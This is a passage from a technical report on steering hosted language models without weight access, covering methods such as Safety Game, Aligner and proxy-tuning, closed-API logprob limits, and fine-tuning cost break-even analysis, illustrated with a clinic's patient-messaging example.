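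For example, a patient asks how much paracetamol they can take for back pain. Reply A gives exact doses, which could harm someone with liver disease, and reply B says to follow the packet and ask a pharmacist.

| Reply | Chance of "helpful" | Chance of "harmful" | M | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exact doses | 80% | 7.4% | 3 | 2 |
| B: general advice | 11% | 1.65% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fallback | 4% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

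With a budget of T = 1, suppose the software returns A with probability a and B otherwise. The average extra risk is 2a + 0.5(1 − a), which reaches the budget when a = ⅓. The average gain in helpfulness is then 3 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔, or about 1.67. Mixing A equally with the fallback also uses the whole budget but gains only 1.5, and B alone gains 1. The solution is therefore to send A to a third of patients and B to the rest.

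The budget limits the average risk, not the risk of each answer. A patient who receives A faces a 7.4% chance of harm, even if other patients receive safer answers. Averaging logarithms also understates the risk. A budget of 1 seems to allow a chance of harm about 2.7 times the fallback's, or 2.7%, but the average chance in this mixture is 3.6%. A clinic would probably prefer a limit on every answer. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh regard the averaging as an advantage because it admits borderline answers that a fixed cut-off would reject. They also allow the software to return the most probable answer every time, which here would be B.

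Errors in the risk scores can push the true average above T. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prove that lowering the budget by 2ε prevents this if every risk score is within ε of the true one. The clinic would first have to estimate ε from human judgments.

Safety Game was compared with six other ways of ranking the same candidates, on five open-weight models and four benchmarks. It came first or tied for first in 14 of the 20 model-benchmark combinations. The table shows the results on the two benchmarks that focus on safety. SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, each with 16 existing replies that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.

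| Model | SafetyBench, correct: Safety Game | SafetyBench, correct: best alternative | SORRY-Bench, unsafe: Safety Game | SORRY-Bench, unsafe: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.8% | 45.7% | 5.1% | 27.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.4% | 49.4% | 14.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1% | 52.5% | 16.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.0% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.1% | 57.4% | 22.3% | 0.9% |

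The smallest model did badly because it judged its own answers poorly. With gpt-oss-20b, the best alternative on SORRY-Bench was far safer than Safety Game, but it mostly chose curt refusals, while Safety Game's refusals included more explanation.

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also compare the linear programme with a simple filter that removes risky answers and returns the most helpful one left. Both methods used the same risk scores from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Safety Game picked a safe reply to 419 of the 440 unsafe requests. The paper's text gives 338 for the best filter, but its table gives 392, which matches the 10.9% unsafe rate listed beside it. Using the table's figure, Safety Game leads by 27 requests instead of 81, and its unsafe rate, averaged over the whole mixture, was higher than the filter's at 15.5%. Always returning the reply that Llama Guard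 rated safest gave 436 safe picks, with slightly less informative refusals. Safety Game also reached 436 with a tighter budget. This is therefore weak evidence for using the linear programme over simpler rules, and the choice of budget seems to matter more.

The method makes little difference on ordinary requests. Its answers to 50 borderline requests about topics such as medication and tax beat a reference answer 97% of the time, compared with 98% for best-of-n and 96% for the filter.

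Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call the method black-box, but its default scores require the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". A customer with text-only access needs a separate scorer such as Llama Guard. None of the tests used a closed model.

### Correcting answers with a second model

If the model never writes a reply that mentions the ambulance, a second model can add that detail. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained small models to make such corrections. Aligner revises answers much as BPO revises prompts, and one trained Aligner can correct the answers of many larger models.

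The training data consist of triples: a question x, an original answer y₀ and a corrected answer y₁. Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions and had several open-weight models answer them. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators then revised the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving answers that already met the principles as they were. Training minimises

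−log μ(y₁ | y₀, x)

where μ is the probability that Aligner gives to the corrected answer after reading the question and the original. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the first answer added to the input. Before the main training, Ji and colleagues also trained Aligner to copy some answers unchanged, which improved its later corrections.

A clinic where nurses edit the model's drafts before sending them already produces such triples. Each consists of the patient's message, the draft and the version the nurse sent.

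Correcting an answer may be easier than writing one because most of the text can be reused. If a 200-word reply lacks only the instruction to call an ambulance, Aligner can copy nearly all of it and add one sentence, while a model that answers from scratch needs the knowledge and fluency to produce all 200 words. Aligner still has to detect the omission, and a small model may lack the medical knowledge to do so in an unusual case.

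An experiment by Ji and colleagues supports the idea. They compared fine-tuned versions of Alpaca-7B, an early open-weight assistant, with the original Alpaca plus an Aligner. On their own dataset, judges preferred the corrected answers to those from supervised fine-tuning by 23 points for helpfulness, and to those from DPO by 49 points, with almost no difference in harmlessness in either case. Aligner has some advantage in this comparison because two models work on each answer instead of one.

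Ji and colleagues then applied the same Aligner to 11 models. The table gives results on six of them for the version with 7 billion weights. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the corrected answer won minus the percentage it lost. The first two columns average the results from two sets of 700 prompts about harmful topics, and the third covers questions that invite common misconceptions.

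| Corrected model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.5 | 26.9 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 2.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 36.6 | 58.9 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 25.0 | 44.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 chat 70B | −0.7 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Average of all 11 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 4.0 |

The paper's abstract reports an average gain in helpfulness of 68.9%, which matches the average for two other tests, on empathetic conversation and summarising dialogues. The 21.9 in the table is the better guide to requests where safety is at stake. GPT-4 judged the answers, and human annotators checked its judgments.

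Aligner helped most with models that had little safety training, such as Alpaca. It hardly changed the safety of Llama 2 chat 70B, which its makers had already trained heavily for safety. A current closed model has probably had far more safety training than any model in the table, so a general-purpose Aligner might add little to it. A clinic's Aligner would have the narrower purpose of correcting a fault that the maker's training left in place.

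The clinic should first try asking the large model to revise its own reply, which requires no training. When Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise and revise its answers, GPT-4's margin was 26.6 points for helpfulness and 15.3 for harmlessness. Aligner's margin was lower for helpfulness, at 17.5, and higher for harmlessness, at 26.9. A newer model may well revise its own work better than GPT-4 did, and a corrector with 7 billion weights could introduce errors into a good reply. Ji and colleagues left conversations with several turns to future work, so the clinic would need to test a corrector on them before relying on it.

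### Guiding an answer sentence by sentence

BBOX-ADAPTER, the method of Sun and colleagues, chooses among partial answers instead of complete ones. The large model writes several versions of the first sentence, and a scorer with 0.1 to 0.3 billion weights keeps the few it rates highest. The large model then writes several versions of the next sentence for each of these, and so on until the answers are complete. With three partial answers and four continuations of each, the scorer compares 12 candidates at every step and keeps three. This removes weak openings early, so the remaining samples go to better ones.

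The scorer, g, learns to rate target answers above the large model's own. The target answers can come from a dataset, from people's choices or from another model's judgments. Sun and colleagues aim for a combined system in which

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P_model(answer | prompt) × exp(g(prompt, answer))

so an answer one point higher on g becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. The software doesn't need to know P_model, because sampling from the model already produces answers in those proportions. As the combined system improves, its new answers become the negative examples for the next round of training, so the scorer has to learn finer distinctions.

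Sun and colleagues report gains of up to 6.77%, but they tested the method on tasks, not on values such as harmlessness or honesty about uncertainty. The clinic could train a scorer on nurses' choices between replies, but it would have to test whether such a small model can judge urgency. Zhang and colleagues also train small scorers over several rounds to guide a frozen model, and compare the result with OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning.

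### Streamed answers and actions that cannot be undone

Many chat services show a reply while the model is still writing it, which conflicts with methods that judge the whole reply before anyone sees it. Tool calls, in which the model uses software to do something such as book an appointment, are even harder to handle because some can't be reversed.

| Method | Access needed | Streamed answers | Irreversible tool calls |
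|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Text only, plus a reward model | Waits for all n replies | Safe only if the software compares proposed calls and runs one |
| IAPO | Text only, plus a reward model or known correct answers | Waits for as many replies as it has chosen | As for best-of-n, and the search needs simulated tools |
| Safety Game | "Yes" and "no" probabilities, or text only with an outside scorer | Waits for all candidates | As for best-of-n, but the budget doesn't cap the risk of each call |
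| Aligner | Text only | Waits for the first reply, then can stream the corrected one | The software must hold each call until after the correction |
| BBOX-ADAPTER | Text only, if the model can continue a partial reply | Waits for the end unless it keeps only one partial answer | The software must hold calls in every partial answer |

Best-of-n need not add a long delay, because the software can request all n replies at once. The total time is then about that of the slowest reply, plus scoring, which hardly matters for a clinic that answers written messages within the hour. For live conversation, *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects an answer one sentence at a time, so a patient could read the first sentence while the model writes the second. But the software can't take back a sentence the patient has already read. If the model opens with "This is probably nothing serious" and only later mentions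 the ambulance, the correction may come too late.

When the candidates are tool calls, the software has to collect the eight proposed calls, score them and run only the highest-scoring one. If it ran all eight, it might book eight appointments or send eight prescriptions to the pharmacy. The scorer therefore has to judge each proposal without seeing its result. A task with several steps also needs a new choice at each step, because the next action depends on what the previous one returned. Trying out whole sequences would require a simulated copy of the booking system.

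Nguyen and Tran-Thanh list choosing between tool calls as a use for Safety Game, but they tested it only on text. A limit on average risk is especially unsuitable for irreversible actions, since a wrong prescription has its full effect however safe the alternatives were. The clinic could use the most cautious option as the fallback, which for a prescription would be doing nothing and asking a doctor. Aligner was trained on questions and written answers, so it may not detect a faulty tool call even if the software holds the call back. If the software has already made a booking, Aligner can correct only the confirmation message.

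## Aligning a model through its token probabilities

Best-of-n and Aligner act only after the model has written a complete reply. If the clinic could see the model's scores for every possible next token, it could change the reply while the model was writing it. The clinic would fine-tune a small model on its own examples and use that model's scores to adjust the large model's scores at each token, leaving the large model's weights unchanged.

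### Proxy-tuning

The softmax function turns logits, the model's raw scores, into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used this to carry the effect of fine-tuning from a small model to a large one. Their method needs two versions of the small model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. All three models read the same text, and the software computes

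steered logits = large model's logits + small tuned model's logits − small untuned model's logits

It then applies softmax, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The subtraction removes what the small model would have written anyway and leaves only the change from fine-tuning.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and the model has reached the decisive point in a reply to a patient with chest pain:

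| Next word | Large model | Small tuned | Small untuned | Steered logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rest" | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 9% | 1% |
| "appointment" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 27% |
| "emergency" | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 24% | 72% |

Fine-tuning raised the small model's logit for "emergency" by 2. The same increase in the large model makes "emergency" 7.4 times as likely relative to "appointment", which is enough to change the reply.

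Liu and colleagues tested the method on the base version of Llama 2 70B. For the small pair, they used the 7-billion-weight base model and the chat model Meta made from it with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They compared the result with Meta's 70B chat model. The last column gives the share of the gap between the 70B base and chat models that steering closed.

| Test | 7B tuned | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B directly tuned | Gap closed |
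|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended requests, % of comparisons won) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM (arithmetic word problems, % correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (% of toxic replies, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

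Liu and colleagues report closing an average of 88% of the gap, though the rounded scores give 87%. The small chat model alone closes 76% by the same measure, which makes the average less impressive. Adding the large model improved on the small model's scores by 9 points in arithmetic and by 3 to 6 points on the other tests, except ToxiGen, where the small model already had a perfect score.

Liu and colleagues used a 7B model that Meta had trained on Python to steer the 13B and 70B base models on coding tasks. The small model alone did better than the steered large model in three of the four comparisons. A clinic that has trained a good small medical model should therefore test it alone before using it to steer a larger one.

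The method seems suited to changing a model's tone. Liu and colleagues found that steering the 13B model changed its most likely next token at 14% to 25% of positions, depending on the test. The words that steering promoted most on TruthfulQA came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide", which reflect a model's way of answering more than its knowledge. The clinic's problem is partly about the way its model answers.

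The customer can also make the steering stronger or weaker, without more training, by multiplying the difference between the small models by a factor. On TruthfulQA, answers became more truthful as the steering got stronger, but they were most informative at a factor of 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

### Plugin

Proxy-tuning trains the small model independently of the large one. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, train the small model together with the large one, so that it learns to correct that particular model.

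Hiranandani and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on wrongly labelled data. If an image classifier learns from photos in which one wolf in five is labelled "dog", it will give "dog" too high a probability, but anyone who knows the error rate can correct its predictions without retraining it. They treat a closed model as if it had learned from a corrupted copy of the customer's texts. In the clinic's case, that copy would often have "appointment" where the clinic's replies have "emergency".

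A full correction would need a table giving the chance of every token replacing every other. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table would have 10 billion entries, far too many to learn from a small dataset. Hiranandani and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which leaves one weight per token. A small language model computes these weights at each step from the text so far. The analogy motivates the method but doesn't fully justify it, because each row of replacement chances has to add up to 1, so a diagonal table can only describe data without errors.

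The formula itself is simple. If b is the large model's probability for a token and r is the small model's, then

new probability = b × r / (sum of b × r over the vocabulary)

In the example above, b is 9%, 67% and 24%. If the small model gives the three words 10%, 20% and 70%, the new probabilities are 3%, 43% and 54%. During training, the software compares the new probabilities with the token that comes next in the customer's text and updates only the small model.

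Hiranandani and colleagues tested Plugin on four sets of short texts, such as descriptions of restaurants and Adidas products. They trained on each set's small validation split. When Llama 3.1 8B stood in for a closed model, the small model was a single-layer transformer. The table gives ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Llama alone | Llama with three examples in the prompt | Small model alone | Plugin |
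|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E NLG | 50.0 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 52.5 |
| Web NLG | 39.8 | 46.5 | 28.8 | 48.7 |
| CommonGen | 24.9 | 31.2 | 34.0 | 50.4 |
| Adidas | 14.9 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 17.6 |

Plugin came first on all four, but it was only narrowly ahead of the small model on the Adidas texts and of Llama prompted with three examples on the restaurant descriptions. Three people also compared 100 Adidas descriptions, choosing the text closest to the real one, and picked Plugin's over those from the three-example prompt in 81% of cases. This measures how well Plugin imitates a house style, not whether its answers are more helpful or safer.

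Another experiment more closely resembles the clinic's task of counteracting earlier training. Hiranandani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on CommonGen sentences about men. Afterwards, only 10% of the sentences the model wrote for the test set were about women. Plugin, trained on a more balanced sample, raised that share to 32%.

Hiranandani and colleagues say that Plugin may struggle with tasks that need complex reasoning, and they don't present it as a substitute for fine-tuning. They ask providers to publish logits along with text, which would let customers adapt a model without the provider releasing its weights. They also list privacy as a drawback of hosted fine-tuning, but Plugin would not solve that problem for the clinic. Training requires the large model's probabilities at every position in the example texts, so the clinic would have to send those texts to the provider.

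### Training the small model with few calls

An earlier method, Consistent Proxy Tuning, also uses the large model's scores when training the small model, which takes a call to the large model for every training example. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of these calls with estimates.

The software first picks about 1% of the training examples, choosing ones that differ from each other, and gets the large model's scores for them. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores for new examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The small model trains on these predictions, and the software calls the large model only when the uncertainty is high.

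Xie and colleagues report that this raised Llama 2 13B's average accuracy on 11 tests from 55.9% to 86.9%, with 1.4% of the calls that Consistent Proxy Tuning makes. But the 7B model used to steer it reached 85.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the gain was available without the large model. With a Mistral pair, the fine-tuned small model scored slightly higher alone (87.5%) than in combination with the large one (87.2%).

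The saving applies only to training. To answer a new question, the software still computes

final logits = small tuned model's logits + 0.8 × (large model's logits − small untuned model's logits)

so it needs the large model's scores for every question. All 11 tests also had answers of a single token, such as "Yes" or "B". A written reply would need new scores for each token.

### What the provider's server has to supply

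To steer a whole reply with any of these methods, the clinic would need three things from the provider.

Full proxy-tuning needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every step. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at two bytes per score, that is 200 KB per step, or 60 MB for a 300-token reply. An API that returns only the five most likely tokens isn't enough, because the steering may raise the score of a token outside the top five.

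The models also have to divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "emergency" as a single token and another splits it in two, their logits don't line up. Liu and colleagues note that makers of closed models often publish their tokenisers, so a customer could train a small model with the same one. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the problem by converting each model's predictions into predictions of the next byte, a unit all models can share. Using this method, a pair of 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B, although the two families use different tokenisers. The steered Llama consistently beat both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model.

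Finally, the API has to let the customer choose a token and have the model continue from there, so each token takes a separate request. At a fifth of a second per request, a 300-token reply would take a minute. Each request also has to include the prompt and the reply so far. With a 500-token prompt, the clinic would send about 195,000 tokens to get that reply, although caching could lower the cost.

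OpenAI's API limited how Liu and colleagues could test proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5. It returned log-probabilities for only five tokens and couldn't continue a partial reply, so they used multiple-choice questions about recent news, where the answer is a single letter. Steering GPT-3.5 with a small model trained on articles about the events raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

Xie and colleagues used a tuned 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model to steer Alibaba's closed model Qwen-Plus, whose API also returned the top five token probabilities. The task was to say whether one statement follows from another. With only 31 API calls during training, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 93.5%. On a test of 275 questions, the steered model answered seven more correctly than Qwen-Plus alone and three more than the tuned Qwen3 model.

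### What closed APIs return now

Providers have become more careful about exposing token probabilities. OpenAI's API has long had a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to a token's logit. A customer who also had access to log-probabilities could push any token into the top five and work out its original score. Research in 2024 showed that outputs like these reveal facts about a hidden model, such as the width of its internal layers, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

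Reasoning models usually give less access to token probabilities. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* lists models up to GPT-6 Astra and warns that the settings they accept can differ, particularly for newer reasoning models. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that most of the GPT-5 series rejects requests for log-probabilities, returning the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". They still got some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, probably because customers can switch off its reasoning. OpenAI plans to shut that model down on 1 April 2027.

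The older GPT-4o also returns log-probabilities, but OpenAI will shut it down in January 2027. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* used them to measure the model's confidence, but had to stop after moving to GPT-5 mini. The clinic would lose the same information.

Fewer models now accept changes to other settings, too. In tests that users posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, GPT-5 nano rejected any change to temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen. The chat version of GPT-5 accepted temperature and logit bias but not log-probabilities, and OpenAI scheduled it for shutdown in July 2026.

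Google has offered log-probabilities for the most likely tokens of some Gemini models through its cloud service, but not through every interface. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for log-probabilities sent through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A forum reply confirmed that this interface didn't yet support them.

Anthropic's API does not return token probabilities. It used to let customers write the beginning of Claude's reply and have Claude continue it, which is useful for any method that builds a reply in pieces. Anthropic withdrew this feature with Claude Opus 4.6.

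### Which methods run today

| Method | On a leading closed model | On an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning, whole replies | No | Yes |
| Proxy-tuning, one-token choices | Only if the API returns log-probabilities for the relevant tokens | Yes |
| Plugin | No | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues' method | One-token choices only, with the same condition | Yes |

If the clinic found a closed model that still returns log-probabilities, the clinic could steer the model's choice among four urgency levels, each labelled with a letter. It could then put the chosen level in the prompt and ask for a reply that conveys it. But the small tuned model might choose the level about as well on its own.

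With an open-weight model, the clinic could use any of these methods or train the model directly. Liu and colleagues compared proxy-tuning with LoRA on Llama 2 70B, and LoRA scored 75.3% against proxy-tuning's 62.7% on trivia questions and 63.0% against 53.9% on arithmetic. Proxy-tuning was much quicker to train. On the same four GPUs, its small arithmetic model took under three hours, while the 70B LoRA adapter took 39. That advantage matters less now that services such as Tinker will train an adapter for a few hundred dollars or less.

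## Paying once for training or paying on every query

The clinic pays for fine-tuning before the first patient uses the model. A longer prompt or best-of-n costs little to set up but makes every query more expensive. Which is cheaper depends on how many messages the clinic answers before the model is retired and the clinic has to pay for fine-tuning again.

### The break-even formula

The comparison needs four numbers:

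- F, the one-time cost of tuning
- p, the price of a plain query to the untuned model
- s, the provider's surcharge on queries to a tuned model, as a fraction of p
- w, the extra cost per query of the weight-free method

After N queries, the tuned model has cost F + N·p·(1 + s), and the weight-free method has cost N·(p + w). The two are equal when

N = F / (w − s·p)

After that many queries, tuning is cheaper. If w is no greater than s·p, each query to the tuned model costs at least as much as the alternative, so the clinic never recovers F. The formula assumes that both methods produce equally good replies.

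### The surcharge on tuned models

In August 2026, Google charged 1.5 times the base price for queries to any tuned model from Gemini 3 onwards, so s was 0.5. By late November, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* listed the surcharge for only three models, and only when customers use them outside Google's global endpoint, which doesn't tie requests to one region.

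One of the three is Gemini 3.5 Flash, the clinic's best candidate for reinforcement tuning. Google Cloud lists only US and EU endpoints for serving the tuned versions, so s is still 0.5 for the clinic. For Gemini 3.8 Flash on the global endpoint, s is zero. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) state that supervised tuning of that model became generally available on 20 November. A clinic that wants 3.8 Flash served from the EU should ask about the price first, because one footnote in the price list exempts the model from the surcharge and another seems to include it.

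### Three cases

Suppose each query has 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Outside the global endpoint, Gemini 3.5 Flash costs $1.65 per million input tokens and $9.90 per million output tokens. A thousand plain queries cost $5.78, and the surcharge adds $2.89. Training costs $10 per million tokens, so one pass over the clinic's 50 million tokens costs $500.

The table compares this with Gemini 3.8 Flash on the global endpoint, at the standard prices that apply from January 2027. Training costs the same for both models.

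| Weight-free method | 3.5 Flash (s = 0.5): w per 1,000 queries | 3.5 Flash: tuning pays after | 3.8 Flash (s = 0): w per 1,000 queries | 3.8 Flash: tuning pays after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt longer by 1,000 tokens | $1.65 | Never | $1.50 | 333,000 queries |
| The same prompt at the cached price | $0.17 | Never | $0.15 | 3.3 million queries |
| Best-of-8 with a scorer | $43.20 | 12,400 queries | $34.02 | 14,700 queries |

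The scorer here is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model. For each reply, it reads 1,200 tokens (the request, the reply and grading instructions) and writes 10. Scoring accounts for $2.77 of the $43.20, and generating the seven extra replies accounts for the rest.

At 100 messages a day, tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash would become cheaper than best-of-8 after about four months. Tuning Gemini 3.8 Flash to avoid a 1,000-token prompt would take nine years to pay off. With 3.5 Flash, tuning can cost less than prompting only if it removes more than 1,750 tokens of instructions from each query.

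The extra cost per query, w, affects the answer most. It is about 260 times as high for best-of-8 as for the cached prompt, because best-of-8 needs 3,500 more output tokens, and output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens. The surcharge matters mainly when w is small, as it is for most prompts, because it can then determine whether tuning ever pays for itself.

Reasoning can also make w large, because Google bills reasoning tokens as output. Google Cloud has advised customers to turn reasoning off or to its lowest setting after supervised tuning, since the model learns to answer without it. Suppose the untuned 3.5 Flash needs the 1,000-token prompt and 500 tokens of reasoning to convey the right urgency, while the tuned version needs neither. Then w rises from $1.65 to $6.60 per 1,000 queries, and tuning, which would never pay for itself at the lower figure, does so after 135,000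 queries.

Most papers on weight-free methods measure quality or training effort but not the price of a query. Mahmud and colleagues are an exception, since their score includes the cost of the samples. Going from 8 samples to 16 would raise the clinic's w from $43 to $92 per 1,000 queries. If scores follow a bell curve, the extra samples would improve the result by about a third of a standard deviation.

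### When caching lowers the price

A provider can store the work its servers have done on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins with the same text. Google gives a 90% discount on these cached tokens, but for Gemini 3.5 Flash it requires at least 4,096 input tokens. The clinic's requests have only 1,500, so it can't get the discounted price in the table's second row with this prompt.

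The clinic could qualify by adding worked examples until its instructions reached 4,096 tokens. If every request then received the discount, the instructions would cost $0.68 per 1,000 queries, less than half the price of the uncached 1,000-token prompt. But automatic caching doesn't guarantee the discount, and the longer prompt is cheaper only if at least 84% of requests get it. Google Cloud says that cached text expires within 24 hours and that most of it disappears sooner. In the forum thread *Low implicit cache hit rate on Vertex AI MaaS GLM 5*, a developer using the open-weight model GLM 5 on Google's platform reported a cache hit rate of 18% to 22%, even though the prompt never changed. This is one user's experience with a different model, but a clinic that gets a few messages an hour has reason to expect misses too.

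Google also offers explicit caching, in which the customer pays for storage and always gets the discount. Storing 4,096 tokens costs about 10 cents a day. At 100 messages a day, storage and cached reads together cost $1.66 per 1,000 queries, so the clinic would get four times as many instructions for almost exactly the price of the uncached 1,000-token prompt.

Google will change its cache pricing again on 12 January 2027. For Gemini 4 Hydrogen and later models, storing text in the cache will cost 125% of the normal input price and reading it back will cost 5%. Caching will then save money only if the text is still in the cache for more than about a fifth of requests.

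### What the formula leaves out

The $500 covers one training run that works the first time. A few failed attempts and a week of an engineer's time could easily bring F to $5,000, which multiplies every break-even point by ten. At 100 messages a day, tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash would then take 3.4 years to become cheaper than best-of-8. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and will shut down its tuned versions 21 months later, so the clinic might well lose its model before recovering the cost of tuning it.

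Weight-free methods have set-up costs too, so F should be the set-up cost of fine-tuning minus that of the weight-free method. The longest GEPA search by Agrawal and colleagues took about 7,000 trial runs, which would cost the clinic around $40 if each run cost as much as a plain query. Building a scorer for best-of-8 takes more work, because nurses have to check which replies it scores highest.

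When a provider retires a base model, a clinic that relies on tuning has to train again on a new model, if the new model can be tuned. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer running a service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro asked when Google would support tuning for Gemini 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro was scheduled to shut down on 17 June 2026, and the customer planned to move to Gemini 3, but no Gemini 3 model could be tuned at the time. Google opened tuning for two Gemini 3 models on 22 June, neither of them a Pro model.

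A clinic that relies on prompts can switch to a new model at once, but it has to repeat the prompt search and have nurses read the new model's replies. Reading 500 replies at three minutes each takes 25 hours of nurses' time, which costs far more than the search. A fine-tuned replacement needs the same check, so the cost of checking hardly favours either method.

Tuning can also keep the clinic on an older model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's price per token is the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash's standard price, but Google's list of tuning prices includes no Gemini 4 model. The clinic may therefore be choosing between a tuned 3.8 Flash and a newer model with a good prompt.

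A tuned model can reply sooner because it doesn't need a long prompt or a round of scoring, though this hardly matters for the clinic's written messages.

An open-weight model on a GPU the clinic rents has no surcharge per query, but the clinic pays for idle hours too. One H100 at the median price of $3.39 an hour costs about $2,440 a month. At 100 messages a day, that is 81 cents per message, compared with 5 cents for best-of-8 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The GPU becomes cheaper than a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash only above about 9,400 messages a day. A clinic with less traffic might still rent the GPU to keep patients' messages on a machine it controls.

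### Training on selected answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, combines the two ways of paying. The clinic uses best-of-8 for a while, or runs it on old messages, and keeps the selected replies as training examples. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to write replies like these on the first attempt. Meta trained Llama 2's chat models partly this way in 2023. The same approach can replace a long prompt if the model writes answers with the prompt and is then trained on them without it.

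Best-of-8 shifts the distribution of the model's answers by a KL divergence of at most log 8 − ⅞, or about 1.2 nats, so training has only a limited change to reproduce. If training reproduced it perfectly, a single reply would on average be as good as the best of eight, at around the 89th percentile of the original model's replies. In practice, a single reply will probably be somewhat worse than that.

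For 5,000 old messages, the clinic would need 40,000 replies. They aren't urgent, so it can use Google's batch service at half price and pay about $116 for the replies and $7 for scoring. Training Gemini 3.5 Flash on the highest-scoring replies, at 1,000 tokens per example, adds $50. The clinic recovers the total of about $170 after about 4,300 queries that would otherwise have used best-of-8.

The low-scoring replies are useful too, because each forms a preference pair with the winning reply to the same message. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends supervised tuning on the preferred answers first, then preference tuning. Google bills each pair for two copies of the prompt plus both answers. If the prompt and each answer are 500 tokens long, 5,000 pairs come to 10 million tokens, which costs $50 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's price list includes preference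 tuning only for that model and its Lite version, so the clinic could not use the pairs this way on a newer Gemini model.

Distillation also makes the scorer's mistakes harder to undo. If the scorer overrates a reassuring paragraph, the clinic can fix best-of-8 by replacing the scorer, but a model trained on the replies the scorer chose will keep writing that paragraph until the clinic retrains it. Nurses should therefore read a sample of the chosen replies before training begins.

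The clinic can collect winning replies from any closed model, including Claude, but it can use them to train only a model with hosted tuning or open weights. Google also sells distillation as a service. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists GLM 5.2 as the teacher and Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 32 billion weights as the students. All of these are open-weight models, so the service doesn't transfer Gemini's behaviour to a model the customer can keep.

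Contracts also limit distillation, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. Tuning a provider's model on its own answers, within that provider's service, doesn't raise this problem, and OpenAI's guide recommended it. Training an open-weight model on Claude's or Gemini's replies is riskier. A model that only answers one clinic's patients hardly competes with a general assistant, but whether it is allowed depends on the contract's wording, and the clinic would have a weaker case if it sold the model to others. An open-weight teacher avoids these contracts, though its licence may have its own conditions. The clinic should also check the terms if a closed model only scores the open model's replies, since the scores are outputs too.

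## How far methods without weight access can replace training

The break-even calculation assumed that a prompt or best-of-n produces replies as good as a tuned model's. Experiments on untuned models partly support this for single replies to ordinary requests, but untuned models fall further behind tuned ones by the second message of a conversation. There are also theoretical limits on what a prompt can make a model with fixed weights do, though they matter more for teaching a model a new skill than for adjusting a finished assistant.

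### The case that alignment is superficial

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a little training should be enough to align it.

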